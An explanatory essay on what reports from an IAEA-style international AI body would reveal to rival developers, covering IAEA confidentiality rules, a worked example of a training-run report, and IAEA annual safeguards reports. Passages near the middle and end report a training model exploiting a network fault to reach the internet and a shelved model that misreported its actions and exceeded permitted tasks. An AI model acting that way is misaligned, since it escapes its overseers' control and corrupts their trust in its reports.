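# What an international AI body's reports to member states would reveal about developers

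## Why a council expects findings and a developer expects secrecy

Researchers have proposed an international body that would review the largest AI training runs, the computations that produce AI models, and some governments have begun to ask for something like it. In some designs, the body would approve a run before it starts. A permanent staff, the secretariat, would examine each run and report to a council of member states, which would govern the body and decide how to respond. These designs are usually based on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material stays in peaceful use and reports to its own council, the Board of Governors.

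Suppose a company asks an international AI body for permission to train a model with twice as much computing power as the company has ever used. The secretariat reviews the company's plans for six weeks and recommends approval, and the council must then vote. One council member is home to the company's closest rival, and its delegate reasonably asks why the secretariat thinks the run is safe. A full answer would tell the rival's government how big the run is, what the company expects the model to be able to do, and perhaps which training method leads the company to expect that. Without an answer, the delegate has to vote without knowing the reasons for the secretariat's recommendation.

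A body that copied the IAEA would have this problem built into its rules. Under Article VI of the Statute of the IAEA, its founding treaty of 1956, the outgoing Board gives seats to the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". An AI council with the same rule would seat the home states of the leading developers. Each of these states would have one vote among more than thirty, so it could not block a rival's training run alone, but it would read the council's papers.

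The size of a training run is measured by its compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, in FLOP (floating-point operations). Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times the figure for GPT-2, and describes 10²⁶ as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny. Regulators use compute as a stand-in for capability because people often learn what a model can do only after training it, through capability evaluations. These test, for example, whether a model could help someone build a cyber-weapon. A reviewer who assesses a run before it starts has no finished model to test and must rely on the developer's forecasts and plans. Belfield proposes that the developer submit evidence of expected capabilities, details of its information security and its plans for testing, all of which a rival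 would like to see. Leaving the developer's name out of the report would do little to hide its identity, since Belfield expects regulators to deal with only five to ten companies.

Belfield gives national regulators the power of pre-approval and has an international agency monitor them. As of late November 2026, no international body approved training runs. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body. More than 30 countries backed a declaration that, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, urged states to explore whether they need a new AI institution. The UN was still coordinating while national governments wrote and enforced the rules. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*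 said it was unsettled who has the power to enforce them.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the United States and China, whose developers are the most obvious rivals, had agreed to talk. The modest agenda covered a channel for AI incidents and an exchange of good practice in testing models before release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In Paris on 9 November, seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a text that, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), would put "non-sensitive" evaluation results in a public directory, though someone will have to decide which results qualify.

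### From the developer to the press

The IAEA's information comes from companies, often through their own governments. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) collects it and sends it on. Under the NRC's *Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, a company may ask that especially sensitive information not leave the country. It must mark the relevant passages and give its full reasons when it submits them. The NRC then weighs the company's competitive position against the United States' commitment to cooperate with the IAEA. If the NRC grants the request, the document stays at a place the NRC chooses, where IAEA staff can still examine it. The NRC can also withhold some information altogether, where the safeguards agreements permit.

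The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972, INFCIRC/153) is the template for inspectors' access. The Board gave it to the Director General, the head of the secretariat, for negotiating with states that have no nuclear weapons. The Agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and it must examine the most sensitive designs on the state's premises if the state requests this. The state must also consent to the inspectors the Agency designates. A home state could therefore turn away a reviewer from a rival country, although the Board may take the matter up if repeated refusals hold up inspections.

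Inspectors are personally bound to secrecy. Article VII.F of the IAEA Statute forbids the Director General and the staff to disclose "any industrial secret or other confidential information" that they learn through their work, and Article VII.G includes guards in "staff". The duty continues after they leave, under a staff regulation that Iran's ambassador quotes in *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). But the ban in Article VII.F is "subject to their responsibilities to the Agency". Those responsibilities include reporting violations to their superiors, and such a report may contain a trade secret.

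The Director General has the same duty and may not take instructions from any outside government. But Article VII.B puts him under the authority and control of the Board, so a council that wants fuller reports has a good deal of leverage over the person who decides what goes into them.

This personal duty under Article VII.F binds the staff but not the Board's governors. Member states promise in the same article not to interfere with the staff, but they do not promise to keep confidential what the staff tell them. The Board writes its own rules of procedure and could add a duty of secrecy, but a governor represents a government, and part of the job is telling that government what the report contains. From there, the report can reach industry or intelligence officials without anyone breaching Article VII.

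The press is supposed to see reports last, but it sometimes gets them early. Iran has complained since 2005 that Western media publish restricted reports before the IAEA Board has met to discuss them. Lawful release takes longer. McIntosh and Burr report in *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say* that the Board decided in 1996 to release its documents after two years but never announced the decision.

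### Why the council hears anything at all

A body could avoid most of this by letting the secretariat decide and telling the council only the outcome, but the IAEA's Statute gives the decision to the Board. Under Article XII.C, inspectors must report any breach to the Director General, who cannot withhold the report because he "shall thereupon transmit the report" to the Board. The Board then calls on the state to remedy any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", so governments make the legal finding using facts from the staff. The Board must also report the non-compliance to all IAEA members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. If the state still does not comply, the Board can cut off assistance and call for the return of materials, and the Agency can suspend the state's privileges of membership.

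Governments that have to impose penalties, and live with the consequences, will want to know what the penalties are for. INFCIRC/153 strengthens their case, because paragraph 19 lets the Board act without proof that anyone diverted material to weapons. The Board need only find that the Agency "is not able to verify" that no diversion took place. Before acting, it must take account of the "degree of assurance" that the safeguards have provided and give the state every reasonable chance to reassure it. Nobody can judge that assurance from a report that gives only a verdict on whether the state met the rule. Paragraph 22 also excludes disputes over these findings from the arbitration available for other disputes, so a careful government has more reason to ask for the evidence first.

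How much a council needs to know also depends on what it may decide. The Statute contains two kinds of approval that require very different amounts of information. Under Article XII.A.1, the Agency can examine the design of a reactor in an Agency project and approve it "only from the view-point" of whether it will serve no military purpose, meet health and safety standards, and allow inspectors to apply safeguards. Under Article XI.E, when a state wants the Agency's help with a project, the Board considers the project's usefulness, its technical feasibility, and the adequacy of its plans, funds and technical staff. An AI council with powers like those in Article XII.A.1 would need information about a short list of conditions, while one with powers like those in Article XI.E could reasonably ask for the developer's business plan.

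### What paragraph 5 allows

Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 is the IAEA's main attempt to give the Board enough information without disclosing everything. It begins by requiring the IAEA to take "every precaution" to guard trade secrets and any other confidential material it comes across in its work.

The ban that follows is broader than the opening suggests. Unless an exception applies, the Agency may not publish or communicate "to any State, organization or person" any information it obtained while carrying out the agreement, even if that information is neither secret nor valuable.

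The exception lets "specific information" about safeguards in the state go to the Board, and to staff members whose duties require them to know it, "but only to the extent necessary for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities". Each staff member must individually need the information, but once the Board needs a fact, every government on the Board can have it, including the one the developer fears most. The paragraph also doesn't specify who judges what is necessary. The Director General presumably decides first, when he drafts a report, but he answers to the Board, and if a majority of governors say they cannot vote without a model's test scores, the scores start to look necessary. The Board also needs much more detail when it suspects a violation than in a quiet year, so the limit protects a developer least when it has most to lose.

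Under the last clause, the Agency may publish summarised information on the nuclear material under safeguards only if the Board so decides and "the States directly concerned agree". The paragraph provides no way to publish anything else. However, a state cannot stop a report of non-compliance by refusing consent, because paragraph 19 refers back to Article XII.C, which sends that report to the United Nations regardless.

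### Companies' secrets, and things nobody can weigh

These rules protect states, but most of the secrets in a training run would belong to companies. The state makes every choice that INFCIRC/153 allows, including whether to object to an inspector, ask for a design to stay on its premises, or agree to the release of a summary. Paragraph 17 provides for claims between the state and the Agency, so a company harmed by a leak would have to persuade its government to bring one. The NRC's procedure gives American firms a hearing, but the NRC makes the decision.

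The interests of a developer and its home state will often coincide, since both want to stay ahead, but they can also differ. A government might agree to publish a summary to calm its neighbours when the developer would rather publish nothing, or it might cite the developer's trade secrets to hide something of its own. An AI agreement that copied paragraph 5 without changes would give the developer no standing in either case.

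The other difference is what the inspectors look for. Nuclear safeguards inspectors count material. Under paragraph 30 of INFCIRC/153, the Agency concludes its technical work by stating how much material is unaccounted for in each accounting area over a given period, with the limits of accuracy. That figure can be of great interest to the Board while being of very little use to a competing reactor builder. When a state takes material out of safeguards for a permitted military use, the Agency even keeps track of the total quantity and composition without gaining "classified knowledge of the military activity". It can do this because the quantity matters whatever the activity is.

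Reviewers of a training run have no single quantity they can conveniently report. They must assess what the model will be able to do and whether the developer's methods will keep it under control. Honest answers consist of competitive information, which a rival could use to catch up or to plan.

The closest equivalent to nuclear accounting would be an inventory of hardware. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the itemised lists of nuclear material that facilities must supply with a possible inventory of a data centre's chips, memory, networking equipment and cooling. Krawec proposes that developers submit the inventory in confidence, but rates the idea as hard to carry out for now because it needs a central body with the power to demand the lists. Such an inventory would also be more revealing than a count of uranium, because chips limit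 compute, which regulators already use to estimate capability roughly.

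## What a finding about a training run gives away

Someone with a list of a data centre's chips can estimate the compute used once they know how long the chips were running, and a report to a council could easily include that number. An invented case, Run A, shows what else a report might reveal. Suppose a developer needs an AI body's approval before offering a model to customers, and the body decides after training, when it can test the finished model. The secretariat has completed its review and sends the council everything it found. A real secretariat would surely leave some of this out, but a full report makes it easier to see what each line would reveal about the developer.

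| Line | Entry for Run A |
|---|---|
| Existence | The developer has trained a new model and has not announced it |
| Dates | 1 March to 30 May |
| Duration | 90 days |
| Site | One data centre, with its name and address |
| Compute band | Between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Capability results | The model found 31 of 40 security flaws that testers had planted in software; the developer's previous model found 12 |
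| Methods | Most of the gain came from a new way of training the model to check its own work |
| Safeguards | The developer encrypts the model's files, and a monitor alerts staff, who can stop the model |
| Conditions | No customers until the model passes a second cyber test in August |
| Outcome | Approved, with the condition above |

A rival learns from the first line that a new model exists, perhaps months before the developer meant to announce it. The rival might hurry its own launch, or delay it to avoid releasing a model that will soon look second-rate. The same line can also reveal roughly how much compute the run used, even if the report doesn't give a figure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, prohibiting larger runs,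 and allowing smaller ones without approval. Under those rules, anyone who hears that a run was approved knows its compute to within a factor of a hundred.

The dates help a rival predict the release. Outsiders already guess at such dates. *GPT 6*, an online tracker page, lists the pre-training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model as running from about January to July 2026, without citing a source. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. With reliable dates for one or two runs, a rival could work out how long a developer usually takes to launch a model after training ends, then apply that interval to Run A.

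If a finding names the site of a training run, a rival would know where to look next. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors could use power meters inside data centres to check how much computing takes place there, with satellite images as a weaker supplement. A rival can't install a meter in someone else's building, but its government may have satellites and some idea of the local electricity supply. A thief or saboteur could also learn from the finding which building matters and when the finished model is likely to be there.

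### From 90 days to a compute figure

The duration looks like one of the duller lines in the report, but it supplies the missing term in a simple multiplication. The compute of a training run is roughly

compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time in seconds

where utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves in practice. Suppose satellite or power data suggest that the site holds 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The H100's peak speed is 989 teraFLOP/s, or 989 trillion operations a second, in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Assume 40% utilisation. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so

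100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The secretariat's band ran from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, a tenfold range. If utilisation was between 30% and 50%, the multiplication gives 2.3 to 3.8 × 10²⁶, less than a twofold range. Other errors could be larger. The rival may have miscounted the chips, some of them may have been doing other work, and the H100's peak roughly doubles if the developer used 8-bit arithmetic. Still, the band protects the developer much less than it seems to. If the duration were withheld and the rival could only guess that it was between 60 and 180 days, its estimate would widen to 2.1 to 6.2 × 10²⁶, even if it had everything else right. Hiding Run A's compute in a total for several developers would not help much if the others could subtract their own figures.

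For some real runs, the other terms are already public. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips used for AI, at its Stargate site in Texas. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, then identified the chips as Grace Blackwell in a post quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. He also mentioned plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for what comes next. So a supplier can disclose a customer's current and planned hardware without an inspector being involved.

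Each Grace Blackwell GPU has a peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16 bits. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. If all of them were used for Astra throughout, the run would total 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days or about 1.6 × 10²⁷ over 180. A rival could work out which total was closer from a report even if the number of days was the only detail it gave about the run.

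### How far compute predicts capability

A compute figure would be more useful to a rival if it reliably showed how good the model was, and it is a decent guide when the training method stays much the same. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow looked at eight text models that Meta released within eight months in 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Meta probably had little time to improve its methods between them. The blogger used the relationship between compute and test scores in those models to estimate how much better OpenAI's GPT-4.5 should be than GPT-4, given ten times the pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 did at least roughly as well as estimated.

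Training compute is a poor guide to a model's capability when the training method changes. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than the weaker model before it. The explanation is a change in how developers divide compute between two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns from an enormous body of text, and in post-training, the developer improves how it uses what it has learned. Most developers used to use about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, new techniques for "reasoning models", which work through a problem before answering, made extra post-training far more useful.

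In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same overall performance by cutting pre-training to $20 million and leaving post-training unchanged. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by test. But a rival who knew only how much compute went into GPT-5 would have expected it to be weaker than GPT-4.5, and would have been wrong about many useful tasks. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

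Epoch AI expected compute to start rising again with GPT-6, which fits OpenAI's later description of Astra's training run as its largest ever. But the total is hard to define. If a large model writes practice material for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that went into the larger one. The final run is also only part of the compute a developer uses. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. A rival that planned only to match Run A's 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP could have enough compute for the final run but none for the failed attempts that come before it.

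The compute and capability lines give away more together than either does alone. Suppose the rival's best model took 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train and finds 25 of the 40 planted flaws. Run A found 31 with about a tenth of the compute. The rival now has good reason to think the developer has a better method, even if the secretariat removed the methods line before sending the report.

### Results, safeguards and conditions

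Capability results are useful without any compute figure. If the rival can obtain the same 40 flaws, it can test its own model on them and see how far behind it is. The jump from 12 to 31 also shows how fast the developer is improving, which may matter more to an investor or a defence ministry than the score itself. A government that learns of the result in June has time to repair its own software, or to try to steal the model, before customers get it in August or later.

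The safeguards line is different because everyone may be better off if rivals copy the safeguards it describes. OpenAI already publishes a fair amount about its safeguards. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document it issued with the model, describes encryption of saved versions of Astra, tighter isolation, and monitoring that alerts staff who can stop the model. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports a further OpenAI statement in November 2026 about a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

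A report becomes dangerous when it describes a safeguard that failed. In the same statement, OpenAI disclosed that on 20 September a model in training had used a fault in its network settings to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. If a secretariat had found the fault first and described it to the council before OpenAI repaired it, anyone who read the description could have used it to break into the network or let a model out.

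A condition can reveal a result that the secretariat has withheld. The August cyber test in the report on Run A suggests that the first test worried the reviewers, even if the report omits the score. Rivals would also learn that the model won't reach customers before August. Even if the report said only "approved with conditions", readers could infer some of this, since an ordinary model would presumably have received a plain approval.

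Baker and colleagues use "confidentiality" mainly to mean protecting models, data and code from unauthorised access, especially theft. Developers need that protection, but people can learn what is in the report on Run A without stealing any of these. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the wider problem and list leaks of sensitive information through verification among the drawbacks of their proposal.

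### How many bits a line carries

Information theory can measure how much each line discloses. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand. A line with *k* possible values carries at most log₂(*k*) bits on average, and it reaches that maximum only if the reader thought all the values equally likely. If the secretariat sorts runs into four compute bands, the band carries at most 2 bits. A duration in whole days, up to a year, carries at most 8.5 bits. Reporting it only as "under three months", "three to six months" or "longer" cuts the maximum to 1.6 bits.

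The outcome usually carries less than its maximum, because people can often guess it. Suppose the council can only approve or refuse, and approves 90% of runs. An answer with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so the two answers are very unequal:

- an approval carries log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits
- a refusal carries log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits

The average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.3, or about 0.47 bits. A refusal can reveal 3.3 bits even though a line with two values has a one-bit maximum, because the maximum applies to the average. If the council refused only one run in a hundred, the average would fall to 0.08 bits, but each refusal would reveal 6.6. The council's decisions would reveal almost nothing about most developers but a lot about the few it refused, so the wording of a refusal needs more care than that of an approval.

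The bits in different lines also overlap. Anyone with Run A's start and end dates can work out the duration, so the duration line adds no information to the dates. The count also depends on what the reader already knows. If the developer of Run A had already told the press which data centre it used, as OpenAI did with Astra, the site line would carry no bits for anyone who reads the news.

Bits measure how surprising a fact is, and a surprising fact may be of no use. Suppose a rival has four ideas for improving its next model and knows that one of them will work, but not which. Each takes six weeks to test. If it tests them one after another until it finds the right one, it will need two and a half tests on average, or 15 weeks. If the methods line in the report on Run A points to the right idea, the rival needs only one test and saves nine weeks on average. Run A's exact start date might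 save it no time, even though the date could carry as many as 8.5 bits and the methods line carried 2.

### Learning that a method works

In that example, the rival still has to make the idea work, but it gains the confidence to spend money on that idea and drop the others. A large test can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, so a single sentence in a council paper could substantially affect a rival's budget.

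OpenAI's o1 is the obvious historical test. When OpenAI released a first version in September 2024, it said it had used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to teach the model to reason at length before answering. It didn't publish the detailed method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way and came close to o1 on several mathematics and coding tests, along with a paper explaining how it was trained. Scher and colleagues estimate R1's training compute at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, so DeepSeek evidently didn't need an enormous training run to catch up.

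OpenAI's o1 may have saved DeepSeek months of work, but the dates can't prove it. DeepSeek had published research on reinforcement learning for mathematics in February 2024, well before o1 appeared, and might have reached R1 at about the same time anyway. OpenAI had also released a working model, so anyone with access could question it and study the answers. A council paper about an unreleased model would give a rival less information.

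The R1 example is also subject to selection bias. People remember R1 because it came so quickly, while a company that hears about a rival's method and fails to copy it has little reason to tell anyone. The case makes it plausible that news of a working method can speed up a rival, but it gives no reliable estimate of how many months a report on Run A would save.

A more recent leak is closer to what a council paper might contain. Before Astra's launch, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would also make its reasoning harder to see. The technique's name, "recurrent depth", soon appeared in headlines, including that of Kahn (2026), *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*. According to Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish article that relays earlier press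 reports, the model passes the same query through a loop several times, which leaves less of its reasoning in readable form. OpenAI reportedly made limited use of the technique in Astra.

Mynet also relayed a report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had discussed the technique. If so, these rivals may have learned little about how recurrent depth works, but it was useful for them to learn that OpenAI thought it good enough to use in its largest training run.

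A few months can matter a great deal in this industry. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might need only about six months to catch up. Epoch AI looked at open models that run on a personal computer and judged that frontier capabilities become widely available in less than a year. On those figures, a leak that saved a rival three months could erase between a quarter and half of the developer's lead, though with such a short lead the secret would soon have lost its value anyway.

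### What developers already publish

One could object that a council paper might mostly repeat what rivals have already read, since developers announce their models, boast about their test scores and publish long safety documents. This is a serious objection for capability results. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores of 98% on the hardest tier of a mathematics test and 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI went further when it released a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, in November 2026. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported OpenAI's claims that the model had helped find 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

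OpenAI also publishes something very like a verdict when it says that a model has reached a level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. By the framework's definition, this meant that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Because that definition was already public, the word "Critical" alone disclosed a good deal about the model. A secretariat that reported only whether a model had crossed a published threshold would disclose the same.

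The objection is much weaker for inputs and methods. The data and training section of Astra's system card gives no compute figure, chip count or training duration. It explains in general terms that the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which had been public since o1. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes the training of two smaller models with the phrase "similar methods as GPT-6 Astra".

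European law makes the company disclose somewhat more, though not always on the subjects one would expect. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which the EU's AI Act requires, has boxes for the amount of training data. OpenAI ticked the top one for text, images, audio and video. For text, that means more than 10 trillion tokens, the short pieces into which developers split text. If every leading developer ticks the same box, a reader who already knows that OpenAI is one of them learns nothing from its answer.

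Some of the plainer entries are more useful to a rival. OpenAI stated that Astra was not a modified version of an earlier model, and that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 had produced some of its training data. It gave 6 August 2026 as the last date of data collection, so some of the training may have taken place within four weeks of the launch. Together, these entries help a rival reconstruct how and when OpenAI built the model, even though none of them is a compute figure or a training recipe.

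Secrecy is strictest for unreleased work. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method for assessing an open model and compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft. Because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential, it asked METR to remove the comparison. METR did so but kept its conclusions. In November 2026, OpenAI admitted METR and three other organisations as resident assessors. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the protocols for this arrangement cover publication and disclosure periods. An international secretariat might have similar access, but its duty would be to report to governments.

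A council paper also differs from a press release in timing and credibility. OpenAI decided when to announce that Astra was Critical, but Run A's developer would have no such choice if the council met in June. A rival may suspect a company of picking the tests on which its model does best, but a score from independent inspectors is much harder to dismiss. The same number could therefore be more useful to a rival when it comes from the secretariat.

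### The model that OpenAI shelved

Companies usually keep failed tests private, but the results for GPT-6.1 Astra became public. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped plans to release the model in October. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform.

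The story gave rivals several details that a report on a refused run would contain. They learned that the model existed and that OpenAI would not launch it in October. They also learned something about the likely cause of the trouble. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks without giving up, but worse at staying within the limits that users set. Any rival training its own model to be more persistent would want to check for the same fault. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* also reported that OpenAI planned to keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour.

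OpenAI disclosed this at least partly by choice, since its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, spoke to The Wall Street Journal on the record. OpenAI may have judged that the public would trust it more for holding the model back, and it could describe the faults in its own words. If a council had refused the model, the secretariat would have had to explain why, and governors would probably have asked for the test scores.

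## Routine annual reports at the IAEA and the chemical weapons body

Refusals would probably be rare, so most of a secretariat's reports to its council would be routine. The IAEA's secretariat has written a routine report on its inspections, the Safeguards Implementation Report, every year since the late 1970s. Each report covers all the states where the IAEA applied safeguards (its system of declarations, inspections and analysis) during the previous year.

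The Director General submits the report to the Board of Governors in the spring, and the Board discusses it in June. The cover is marked "For official use only" and "Restricted Distribution", which in practice means that member states may read the report but the public may not. According to *IAEA Nuclear Oversight Grew in 2019* (Davenport, 2020), the IAEA gave the report for 2019 only to its member states. That group is much larger than the Board, since most member states don't have a seat on it at any given time.

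The report for 2019 was restricted, but it leaked within two weeks. The Director General dated it 29 April 2020, and Iran's ambassador commented on it on 6 May. On 12 May, a law blogger wrote in Arms Control Law's *2019 IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report* (2020) that a friend had supplied a copy, so the blog's readers could study the report before the governors met to discuss it in June. The blog also hosts a leaked copy of the report for 2018.

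The IAEA publishes two sections of the report. Section A, the Safeguards Statement, gives the year's conclusions in less than two pages, and Section B is a longer Background. In both leaked reports, the Director General invites the Board to "take note" of the whole document and to authorise the release of these two sections. The public therefore gets the same conclusions as the governors, but without most of the data behind them.

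The Board can also release other restricted papers. In June 2026, the UK and allied governments jointly asked for two reports on Iran to be made public (*NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026).

### One report, section by section

The leaked *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (IAEA, 2020) mixes several levels of detail.

| Part | Subject | Level of detail | Meant for release |
|---|---|---|---|
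| A. Safeguards Statement | Conclusions for the year | Groups of states, mostly without names | Yes |
| B. Background | The states behind each conclusion, problem cases, budget totals, agreements in force | Mostly by state | Yes |
| C. Safeguards implementation | Results of the year's work | By group of states | No |
| D. Areas of difficulty | Late information, refused access | Numbers of states without names, at least for access | No |
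| E. Effectiveness and efficiency | Equipment, samples, new methods | Mostly worldwide | No |
| F. Expenditures and resources | Money and staff | Totals, with estimated costs by state | No |
| Appendix I | Data on safeguards activities | Totals for all states | No |
| Appendix II | Data on safeguards activities | By group and by state | No |

A short Section G, also restricted, covers voluntary reporting and the monitoring of two further elements, neptunium and americium.

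The worldwide totals reveal very little about any one plant or company. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports the newest totals, which come from a video the IAEA showed in November 2026. In 2025, the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals.

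The data on individual states are more revealing. Davenport found in the report for 2019 that the IAEA carried out 432 inspections in Iran, up from 385 the year before and about a fifth of the world total. Iran also received 33 of the 149 visits the IAEA made under its short-notice access powers. The agency spent €20.4 million on its work there, about an eighth of its safeguards spending.

None of this information would help anyone build a better reactor, but the same kind of data might be more sensitive in an AI report. If an appendix showed that inspectors had visited one developer forty times and its rival four times, readers would suspect that the first developer had a much larger programme or that the secretariat was worried about it. The cost of each review would also roughly indicate how long it took.

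The report gives only a number for some of the most awkward facts. Davenport noted that three states had refused inspectors access to certain areas inside declared facilities, and that only one of these cases was resolved during 2019. Five states did not give inspectors access in time. The report didn't name any of these states, so a governor could learn that the problem existed but not which governments had caused it.

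Elsewhere the secretariat names individual buildings in the Background, which is meant for the public. The Background does little more than list most states, but it gives Syria and North Korea several paragraphs. The secretariat repeated its assessment that a destroyed building at Dair Alzour in Syria was very likely an undeclared reactor. It also reported signs of a March 2019 test of part of the cooling system of a new reactor at Yongbyon in North Korea. The IAEA had no inspectors in North Korea and relied on sources such as satellite images, so it could report this without revealing anything the country had shown it in confidence.

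The report treats Iran differently. The Background covers the country's commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal in one paragraph and leaves the detail to ten separate reports, listed by number, that the IAEA had sent to the Board during the year.

### What a conclusion covers

The Statement's conclusions come in grades, which depend partly on how much access a state has accepted. Most states have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which follows the INFCIRC/153 template and covers all nuclear material in peaceful use. Many also have an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. For 2019, the secretariat reached these conclusions:

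- For 69 states with both agreements, it concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". The IAEA calls this the broader conclusion.
- For another 62 states with both agreements, and for 44 with only the comprehensive agreement, it concluded that "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities".
- For India, Israel and Pakistan, it reached a conclusion only about the material, facilities and other items that their agreements covered.
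- For the five nuclear-weapon states that are parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it reached a conclusion only about material in facilities that the IAEA had selected.
- For ten parties to the same treaty that had not yet brought a comprehensive agreement into force, and for North Korea, it reached no conclusion.

For the lower of the top two grades, the secretariat must find no sign that a state has diverted its declared nuclear material, meaning the material it told the IAEA about. For the higher grade, the broader conclusion, it must also find no sign of undeclared material or activities. The secretariat evaluates everything it knows about the country's nuclear work, visits further places where necessary, and deals with every anomaly it has found. Some member states, including Russia, have disputed how it makes these judgements.

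The lower grade doesn't imply wrongdoing. In 2019, Mexico and Cyprus received it because the secretariat hadn't finished looking for undeclared activities. States with no additional protocol, such as Brazil and Argentina, couldn't receive the broader conclusion however well they behaved, because the IAEA lacked the access needed to reach it.

Even the broader conclusion reveals almost nothing about a particular facility. Japan and the Holy See received the same one for 2019, although Japan has a plant at Rokkasho for reprocessing used nuclear fuel, where it runs a laboratory jointly with the IAEA. The Holy See has a small quantities protocol, a simplified arrangement for states with little or no nuclear material. An AI secretariat that reported only that a developer had met the rules would reveal similarly little, provided that the rules themselves didn't reveal what the developer must have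 built.

A broader conclusion lets the IAEA carry out fewer inspections at a state's declared facilities, and states like to advertise it. In *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (2026), Japan's representative said that Japan had received it every year since 2004. In Gulf News' *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*, the head of the UAE's nuclear regulator celebrated his country's fourth in a row. AI developers would surely advertise a good verdict too. Once most of them had done so, customers and rivals would start to wonder about any developer that had stayed silent.

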